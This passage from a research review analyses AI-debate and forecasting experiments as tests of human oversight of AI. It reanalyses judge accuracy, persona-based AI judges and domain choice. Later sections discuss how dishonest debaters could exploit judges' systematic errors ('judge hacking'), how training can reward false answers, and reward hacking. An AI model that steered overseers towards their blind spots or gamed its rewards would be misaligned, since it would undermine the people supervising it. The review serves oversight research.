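The NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate change. Its abstract reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. Since the advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, the figure for climate was presumably closer to 4. The abstract breaks down results by belief only for COVID-19, so it offers no evidence on whether debate helps climate sceptics. In an earlier climate test with only AI judges, about 80% of the claims were true, so a judge could have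 scored about 80% by calling every claim true.

### Beliefs about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues covered ten scientific and technological developments, with ten questions on each. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and moved on after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Finally, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements and chose again.

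This way of recruiting is much cheaper than screening. Rahman and colleagues kept only about one person in ten, whereas people divide roughly in half on an obscure subject. Where one side was overrepresented, a script dropped some of its members at random. The general belief also predicted people's errors far better than the COVID-19 labels had. In the main debate condition, people with the right general belief chose the right specific statement 62% of the time before the debate, compared with 20% for people with the wrong general belief.

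In the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people who read a debate, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among 80 who talked to a consultant. The two groups were ten points apart before anyone had read an argument. Chance can easily produce such a gap between groups this small, but it affects how to interpret the gains, because guessing alone would have brought the debate group up to 50%, more than half of its improvement. With only 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is not reliably different from 50%.

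The individual changes of mind are better evidence that people learned something. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If people had switched at random, more would still have gone from wrong to right, because more started out wrong, but nine or ten of the 23 would have gone from right to wrong. Four or fewer would do so by chance only about once in 70 times.

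Two other conditions in the same paper had people read a debate and answer again before discussing it with other judges. Adding those 232 people to the original 92 brings the starting figure close to 50%, which largely removes the problem with guessing.

| General belief before the debate | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
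| Right | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| Wrong | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Both groups | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

The overall gain is 10 points, which is smaller than the headline 16 but much more certain, and similar to the 7-point gain in the COVID-19 experiment. The final accuracy of 59% is clearly better than guessing.

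Carro and colleagues observe that people with the wrong general belief improved most, but the last two columns make this look less encouraging. These people corrected 33% of their wrong answers and changed 28% of their right answers to wrong ones, which is close to what they would have done by guessing again at random. The arguments may also have pulled them towards the truth while their general belief pulled them back. Their accuracy remained below 50% in any case. The clearest sign of learning is among people whose general belief was already right, who corrected mistakes at three times the rate at which they made new ones.

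A majority vote of three judges raised accuracy to 62.5%, about what one would expect from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. But a vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share. Accuracy was 83% in groups where most members began with the right general belief and 42% in groups where most began with the wrong one. Discussion among judges made them more confident but no more accurate.

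### Debate compared with consultancy

Carro and colleagues report a significant improvement with debate and no significant change with consultancy, but showing that debate did better requires comparing the two directly. In the final scores, 53 of 92 judges were right with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy, a difference of 9 percentage points that chance could easily produce (*p* is about 0.3). With all 324 debate judges, the difference is 10 points and *p* is about 0.13. Comparing the changes instead of the final scores gives the original debate group an advantage of 19 points, but part of that advantage arises because the group happened to start with a lower score.

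The changes of mind in the two experiments do show a common pattern:

| Experiment | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 16% |
| | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of mistakes as debate in both experiments. Debate's advantage came from people who started with the right answer and kept it. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges abandoned 85 correct answers, 71 of them in sessions where the consultant argued for a falsehood. In a debate, an opponent would have answered the consultant. These experiments therefore suggest that debate protects judges from a one-sided false case, but they provide little evidence that it corrects mistaken beliefs better than a single adviser does. Much of that protection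 might be unnecessary in open consultancy, where the adviser is usually right.

### Weaknesses in the technology questions

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA's website, and no expert in the subjects checked them. In the question about supersonic flight, the statement marked false is largely accurate, except perhaps about why the work stopped. The American government paid for work on a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this history could have chosen that statement for good reasons and been marked wrong. Another pair is about whether 3D printing has produced human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ. The whole effect is 10 points, so a few bad items could matter a good deal.

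A larger problem is that the true general statement is the optimistic one for all ten topics. For example, supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror molecules exist, and astronomers have photographed a black hole. If reading a debate full of technical detail made people readier to believe in impressive technology, their accuracy would rise on every topic even if they judged arguments no better. In the earlier model, this lean towards one kind of answer is *b*, and here it cannot be separated from the skill term *s*. Adding some technologies that many people wrongly think exist would fix this.

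In one condition of the experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, someone who had learned from the first debate that supersonic airliners flew should do better on a question about a crash in 2000. These people were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on their initial questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance. Even a clear improvement could have come from better knowledge or greater optimism.

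The rules of the debate also helped the honest side. The debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout from the false general belief. In the example about American policy, it could not describe the cancelled airliner while admitting that Concorde flew. It had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger plane, while its opponent gave the year Concorde entered service. But the judges had no verified quotations like those in hidden-text debates and were told not to look anything up. Unless they already remembered Concorde, they could not check either debater's claims, which may be why accuracy stayed below 60%.

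### AI judges with personas and planted beliefs

People with known beliefs are expensive to recruit, so both teams also tested AI models in their place. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including age, politics, religion and answers about COVID-19. GPT-4o judged debates with 77% accuracy when given these personas, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people.

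The paper presents this as a promising result for AI supervision, and it may be. But the personas were too accurate to be good imitations of people. They also matched individual human verdicts no better than plain GPT-4o did. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one.

The researchers compared these rates with 50%, but two accurate judges will often agree simply because both are right. If a person is right 70% of the time, a persona is right 78% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on

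0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 61%

of the claims. The actual figure was only 5 points higher. For GPT-4o without a persona, the same calculation gives 58%, so its agreement was 10 points higher than expected. Adding the human's beliefs and background seems to have made the model less like that human. Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52% to 65%, although some of that could come from the person and the model both following the consultant.

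Carro and colleagues planted beliefs for a different reason. Most of their AI judges could already answer correctly, which left few mistakes for a debate to correct. So they told each model to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, and measured its accuracy before and after the debate. The first row repeats the results for the 324 people.

| Judge | Right belief: before | After | Wrong belief: before | After |
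|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 70% | 28% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 93% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 99% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 95% | 18% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 100% | 6% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 100% | 4% | 20% |

The planted beliefs had a much stronger effect than people's real ones. With debate, the belief term *k* fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 in people but rose from 2.1 to 2.5 in Claude Sonnet 4. An experimenter who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate entrenches mistaken beliefs, while one who tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro would have concluded that it weakens them.

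These differences may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they weigh evidence. The prompt told the judge to respond authentically from its assigned belief and not to rely on general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may find these instructions contradictory. Without a planted belief, the models in the table scored between 84% and 93% before the debates. A model told that supersonic aircraft don't exist is therefore usually pretending to believe it, while a person who holds that belief has no contrary knowledge to suppress.

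The researchers also tried to plant beliefs in three small open models by altering their internal activity. They recorded the patterns associated with playing certain characters, then kept activity close to those patterns while the models judged. Physicists and astronomers supplied the correct beliefs, while characters such as a religious pessimist or a person afraid of flying supplied the incorrect ones. The method assumes that such people hold these beliefs. On its own, it produced the intended answer only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple instruction.

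The order of the arguments also had a strong effect on these small models. When Gemma was instructed to hold the correct belief, it was right 95% of the time if the true side's argument came first and 29% if it came second. Anyone using such a model as a substitute for a biased person could easily mistake this order effect for an effect of belief.

AI judges are worth testing to learn how well AI models supervise other models. They can also expose problems, such as the effect of argument order, before an experimenter pays human judges. But neither study shows that an AI judge with a persona or a planted belief predicts how a person with that belief will respond to a debate, and on the evidence so far AI judges are poor substitutes for human ones.

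### Debaters' beliefs and questions without an answer

AI debaters also have leanings, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* using 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept only the questions that each model answered consistently across wordings. They treated that consistent answer as the model's belief.

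Before some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it. The models often abandoned their own answer for the one the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective rather than play the character described.

All four models won more often when they argued for their own answer, which the researchers take as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have favoured the same answers as the debaters, since language models often agree about moral dilemmas. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, and the researchers suspect that its beliefs played a large part. Making every model argue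 both sides cancels out differences in debating ability but leaves in place any advantage a side has because it appeals to the judge.

The second debater usually won when it could read the first one's latest argument before replying. In the later experiment, however, the small open models favoured whichever argument came first. Together, the two studies suggest that experimenters should present arguments in both orders.

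Subjective questions can show what sways a judge, but they can't measure oversight skill, because without ground truth nobody can say whether a judge who changed sides became more accurate. They do raise the issue of whether the debater assigned the true answer also believes it, which factual experiments usually leave out. On questions about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft, a capable model usually believes the true answer. If models do argue better for what they believe, the honest side has an advantage in factual experiments that it would lose on questions where the AI is mistaken. Experimenters could check for this by asking the debaters for their own answers beforehand and reporting separately the debates in which the model believed the false answer.

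## Forecasting questions as a test of oversight

A forecasting question has no answer yet, unlike the questions about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft. If two AI systems debate in March whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, neither they nor the judge can recall the answer, and in June everyone learns it without having to trust a fact-checker. Forecasting doesn't rule out background knowledge, however, since the judge may still know a lot about central banks.

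The test only works if the event is still in the future when the AI makes its forecast. Researchers often save time by asking about past events that happened after a model's training supposedly ended. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information about the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three AI models 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. On 27% of them, all three models were right and more than 95% sure. Spiro treats this as a sign that the models had seen the answers, though some of those questions may just have been easy.

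### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters give probabilities, so a single forecast is rarely just right or wrong. Researchers often use the Brier score, as Rahman and colleagues did for their debate judges. For one forecast, it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A judge who gives the rate cut an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions.

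If the event really has a chance *q* of happening, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The second term is luck, which skill can't remove. Suppose the rate cut has a 70% chance. A judge who says 70% is exactly right and can expect a score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.22 expected for a judge who says 80% or the 0.25 for one who says 50%. If the cut happens, as it will 70% of the time, the judge who said 80% gets a better score than the one who said 70%.

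### Delay, luck and correlated outcomes

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark with 1,000 new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others from templates filled in with public data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The template questions have deadlines from seven days to ten years away, and the longest are too long for most oversight research.

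To rank forecasters sooner, ForecastBench scores unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing models, but it rewards a judge for agreeing with the crowd. Copying the crowd is also hard to beat when forecasts are scored against real outcomes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions to test. Of these, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given, and none reliably beat it. An oversight experiment therefore needs to hide the market price from judges or use it as a baseline.

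Luck determines how many questions an experiment needs. Suppose one judge always gives the true chance *q* and another is always off by *δ*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

31 × *q*(1 − *q*) / *δ*²

independent questions. If *q* is 70%, that is about 165 questions when the second judge is off by 20 points, 660 when off by 10 and 2,600 when off by 5.

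Real differences can be much harder to detect. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals were ahead by 1.25 points on the platform's own scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. With scores that vary this much, confirming such a small lead would take about 1,650 questions, roughly four times the number of sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes another system whose developers tested it on 64 live markets and said these were too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

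These calculations also assume that the questions are unrelated. Karger and colleagues point out that a record high for the American stock market probably has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but a lot to do with whether there is a recession. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the differences between two judges' scores have a correlation of *r* within each group, then *n* questions are worth only

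*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 660 questions provide as much information as 120. Ten questions about the consequences of one election may be little better than one.

### AI and the best human forecasters

In the first ForecastBench comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model. By spring 2026, their lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one ranked above them on market questions.

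*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The newest models have answered none of the questions the humans did, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The AI team was 20 points behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the latest season, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting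 questions, and much better than most people.

Sandwiching requires experts who know more than the AI, and such experts are becoming hard to find in many fields. With forecasting questions, experimenters can check answers against the outcome instead. They also don't have to hide a text from judges to give the AI an advantage, because most people they could recruit are already worse forecasters than the AI.

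### Six questions and two assistants

An early experiment shows how hard it is to find out what a judge contributes. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December. Each person had one of three chat assistants. The first was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The third, given to the control group, was a much weaker model that refused to give forecasts.

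The table shows each group's average error, in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and each strong assistant's error when the researchers asked it the question directly.

| Question | Weak assistant | Careful assistant | Noisy assistant | Careful assistant's own error | Noisy assistant's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% | 13% |
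| Sea arrivals in Europe | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% | 471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% | 57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% | 46% |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% | 322% |
| Dollar–rouble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

Both strong assistants reduced the average error, by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them could be chance. This was surprising, because the careful assistant's own forecasts were better on all six questions. People may have recognised and ignored the noisy assistant's bad numbers, which would be oversight skill. But they may also have benefited from having to think in numbers, whatever the quality of the advice. The study did not compare people's forecasts before and after the advice, so it can't show that the gain came from judges telling good advice from bad.

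The result also depends heavily on one question, about Bitcoin's hash rate. This is a very large number that measures the network's computing power, and some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The noisy assistant's group did better on this question mainly because they gave much higher numbers. Without it, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, a significant difference. However, the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the results. The two assistants' groups each did better on three of the six questions, and recruiting more participants would not have made up for the small number of questions.

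The study also had no group without an assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that the assistants made people forecast worse than they would have alone, but they can't rule it out from their data.

### Judging someone else's forecast

A judge can improve an AI's forecast without evaluating it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the AI says 80% and the judge says 60%. Each forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.22. Their average, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, even though the judge hasn't read the AI's reasoning. Beating both the AI and one's own unaided forecast is therefore not enough to show oversight skill. The judge should also beat a fixed blend of the two, such as a simple average, with the weights chosen in advance.

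An experimenter can measure how far a judge moves towards the AI:

weight on the AI = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast)

A judge who starts at 40%, sees the AI's forecast of 70% and moves to 55% has given the AI a weight of one half. A judge who always gives it the same weight is only averaging, or deferring if the weight is 1. A skilled judge gives more weight to good forecasts than to bad ones. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, so experimenters could also plant errors, such as a wrong base rate, and see whether judges give the flawed forecasts less weight. Schoenegger's noisy assistant was a rough version of this test.

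Some evidence suggests that forecasting well and using AI forecasts well are separate skills. Schoenegger and colleagues found that better forecasters gained no more from the assistants than others did, although their measure of skill relied heavily on three quick probability questions. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gave 77 people live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. General cognitive ability had a correlation of about 0.45 with better forecasting among people without AI, but only 0.10 among people with AI, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 42.

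Ming multiplies Brier scores by 100, so always saying 50% would score 25. People without AI scored 14.7, and the four AI models averaged 5.5 on their own. Ming then divided the people with AI into three groups according to how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

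The average for all 42 is 13.6, hardly better than people without AI and much worse than the models. Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned with the AI and writes that they matched or beat the market, but the market's own score was slightly better, at 3.5. Ming assigned the styles afterwards, so good forecasters may have worked differently from bad ones. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers also did much worse than the AI, which is odd. The pilot is better evidence that average results hide large differences between people than that any style of working causes good forecasts.

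Sometimes even a skilled judge has nothing to add. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a judge who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. In their simplest model, the judge can be sure of gaining from the AI only if

*γ* < *δ* × *u*

Here *γ* is the most that the judge's and the AI's errors might overlap, *δ* is the least that the AI's forecasts might track the truth, and *u* is the share of the variation in the judge's forecasts that is error. (This *δ* is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula.) The more the judge and the AI make the same mistakes, the better the AI or the worse the judge has to be before using the AI is safe.

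Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and GPT-5's on ForecastBench questions, and Spiro found an average of 0.77 between pairs of AI models. These figures exaggerate how similarly the forecasters think, because everyone's errors depend on the same outcome. If two forecasters' guesses vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors on events that happen half the time will still have a correlation of 0.86. But direct attempts to combine forecasts have also been disappointing. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that averaging the best human expert's predictions about new companies with the best model's did not improve on the model alone. A judge who fails to improve an AI's forecasts may therefore lack skill, or may have had no useful information that the AI lacked.

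Forecasting is also a poor test of whether judges can catch lies. An adviser can misquote a statistic or hide its real opinion, but it can't knowingly defend a false answer when nobody knows which answer is false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) mixed forecasts with trivia and questions about illusions. People scored 70% alone, 82% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them towards the right answers and 55% when it steered them towards the wrong ones. These averages cover all three kinds of question, so they don't show how well people resist misleading advice about the future.

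### Beliefs about the future

People can prefer a particular outcome even when they can't know the answer from memory. *When Prophecy Bends* (Granberg and Brent, 1983) found that in American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, about four people expected their preferred candidate to win for every one who expected that candidate to lose. Wishful thinking is one explanation. Another is that people tend to live among others who vote as they do, which would give them an honest but mistaken impression of who is ahead. Some people may also come to prefer the candidate they expect to win.

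Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) found that Republicans became much more optimistic about the American economy after Donald Trump won in 2016, while Democrats became more pessimistic. Their household spending did not change to match. Perhaps many people were expressing support for a party rather than a belief they would act on, as some of Bullock's participants seem to have done before he paid them for correct answers.

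Partisanship is harder to correct for in forecasting than in fact-checking. A fact-checking experimenter can choose equal numbers of true and false claims that favour each party, but a forecasting experimenter doesn't know in advance which answers will turn out to be true. Suppose an election is evenly matched, and two judges read the evidence equally well, but each leans ten points towards their own party. The Democrat gives the Democratic candidate a 60% chance and the Republican gives 40%. If the Democratic candidate wins, the judges' Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The gap of 0.20 is due entirely to who won, and is nearly twelve times the superforecasters' lead over AI in spring 2026. Every other question that depends on the same election will favour the same judge.

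Experts' theories can have a similar effect. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He called experts who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs were less accurate, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. When events proved them wrong, they were also more likely to argue that they had nearly been right or had only got the timing wrong. So an expert judge may know more about an AI's argument but also have a favourite theory to protect.

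In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether eight weeks of discussion could narrow the disagreement between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. On the log-odds scale, the gap shrank only from 5.8 to 5.3. The participants also looked for short-term questions whose answers might change their minds, but they expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the remaining gap.

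This doesn't show that either side reasoned badly. People who have already heard each other's arguments have little reason to change their views, and careful readers can start from very different assumptions about how often new technology causes disasters. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, so an experiment that used such a question could measure whether a debate changed judges' minds, but not whether it made them more accurate.

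Short-term questions about AI are easier to score, but their answers all tend to depend on how fast AI improves. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated that speed every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. A judge who simply expected fast progress would have beaten more careful readers on many of these questions.

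### Which questions isolate judging

The best forecasting questions for measuring oversight skill are numerous, mostly unrelated, resolve within weeks, and concern things on which judges have no party line or favourite theory. Many of ForecastBench's template questions qualify. Few judges care whether protests in Niger rise by 10% next month, and a program can write thousands of such questions about different countries and quantities. But an AI's case may consist of little more than a base rate and a recent trend, so a judge who checks those two numbers has checked nearly everything. Success on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge can follow a long argument.

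Questions about unusual events, such as whether a particular company will file to go public by March, give the AI more to argue about, but they are more likely to have a public market price that a judge could copy, and experimenters have to write them one at a time. Elections, the economy under a particular president and the long-term dangers of AI are poor choices for isolating judging skill, though elections could help researchers study partisan bias if they collected forecasts across many contests.

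Questions about what a policy would do are closest to the decisions people want AI advice on, and they are the hardest to score. The forecast has no outcome to compare with if the government never adopts the policy, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise if it does. Alexander describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to study such forecasts in a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

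## Choosing and checking a domain for an alignment evaluation

Judges often already have strong opinions on the questions where people most want AI advice, such as what a policy would do. Researchers disagree about whether oversight experiments should use such questions. Some prefer neutral domains, such as Lojban grammar or the plots of old science fiction, where nobody cares which answer is right. Others prefer contested domains, because the people who judge advanced AI will have their own opinions and interests, including about whether the AI is safe.

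### The case for each kind of domain

Scores from a neutral domain are easier to interpret because judges' politics can't explain a failure. The experimenter can then look for the fault in the protocol, the debaters or the judges' reasoning. Neutral tests can also distinguish strong reasoners from weak ones with fewer verdicts, as they did in Gustafsson's experiments.

A neutral domain can also be the more realistic choice. Buhl and colleagues present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. One of its sample tasks is to work out how a computer-use tool should cache information. Hardly anyone has political views about caching, so a developer who uses AI only for such work would learn more from a test on code than from one on gun control.

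The case for contested domains is that judges who do well when they have no stake in the answer may do badly when they have one. Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a debater could ever talk a judge out of a false belief. A debate follows only one path through the possible arguments, so the honest debater may rely on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge rejects, and lose despite making a correct argument. A test on lease notices can't reveal this problem because judges have no prior beliefs about them for the argument to contradict.

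Some of the most important verdicts will also be about AI. A person deciding whether a model is safe to release may own shares in the company that made it, or have warned for years that such models are dangerous. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A developer can keep value judgements out of the AI's research tasks, as Buhl and colleagues do, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the AI with those tasks.

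Both arguments are sound, and they support different uses. A neutral domain is better for testing whether judges can follow an argument at all, or which of two protocols helps them more. Testing whether they still follow an argument when they dislike its conclusion requires a contested domain.

### Matching neutral and contested questions

One experiment can do both if every contested question has a neutral twin with the same logical structure, just as Kahan paired his gun table with a skin-cream table. Suppose an AI argues that a city's ban on diesel cars reduced asthma, because hospital admissions fell by 12% afterwards. The flaw is that admissions fell just as much in nearby cities without a ban. In the neutral twin, the AI argues that a new feed reduced lameness in a flock of sheep, because cases fell by 12%, and the flaw is that they fell just as much on nearby farms that didn't use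 the feed. The two arguments have the same length, figures and number of steps, and the flaw is in the same place. Each argument also needs a sound version, in which the nearby cities or farms saw no fall.

The experimenter can then estimate skill (*s*) and the influence of belief (*k*) separately for each kind of question. If *k* is higher on the diesel questions but *s* is the same, judges examine the arguments equally well on both kinds of question but lean towards their own side on the diesel ones. A panel with members from both sides could offset some of that bias. If *s* is lower on the diesel questions, judges are examining those arguments less well, and a mixed panel would have less skill to combine.

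Questions with the same logic can still differ in difficulty. Most people know more about cars than about sheep, so the experimenter should check that judges without a view on diesel do equally well on both. Judges should also know that the cases are invented and that both answers are equally likely, so they have no good reason to guess from their beliefs about the real world.

### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

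Buhl and colleagues argue that judges' random errors should average out during training, and that only systematic errors threaten safety. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time, and training rewards a model whenever they accept its answer. If the errors are random, a true answer earns the reward 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so the model earns the most reward by giving true answers. If judges are instead always right on nine subjects and always wrong on a tenth, their accuracy is still 90%, but the model earns the most reward by giving false answers on the tenth subject.

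A debater that can influence what the debate is about may do more damage than this. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest juries as a partial remedy.

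Juries help only if their members make different mistakes, and Voudouris warns that pooling verdicts can amplify a bias that jurors share. If a shared bias makes each of three jurors right only 40% of the time on some subject, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

Most experiments measure average performance. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results don't show how judges would cope with a debater free to look for the claims judges assess least accurately.

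Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to design a debate that tolerates some systematic error. The starting assumption is that people are wrong about at most a small share *ε* of the questions in some distribution *μ*, though nobody knows which ones:

Pr<sub>*x*∼*μ*</sub>(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ *ε*

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also replace the human judge's answers to any questions he chooses, as long as those questions make up no more than *ε* of the distribution. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument survives whichever answers Bob replaces, so she can't win by exploiting a few human mistakes.

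The difficulty is choosing *μ*. It could describe the questions people normally meet or the questions trained debaters end up asking them. Even if people get only one ordinary question in a thousand wrong, a trained debater might ask mostly questions that people get wrong. A test on ordinary questions would then greatly underestimate the error rate in debates. Irving notes that developers can observe the second distribution in the behaviour of trained debaters, so experimenters should take some of their test questions from those debaters' transcripts.

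In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish *ε* when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers. Irving also suggested raising *ε* until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this "isn't amazing". That method finds the highest error rate the system can guard against while still making progress, and people may err more often than that. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what level of systematic error would be low enough.

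Judges can still make the same errors when the subject is neutral. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a style, such as needless jargon or extra length, meant to exploit a human bias. The researchers gave this style to the truthful side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate its effect from that of the truth. On average, the style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

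The researchers kept only the debates in which the style changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary jargon or wordiness probably has a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so choosing debates this way is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses.

### What happened when debate became the training signal

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how training affects a judge's reliability. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They kept the known answers out of the reward and used them only for measurement.

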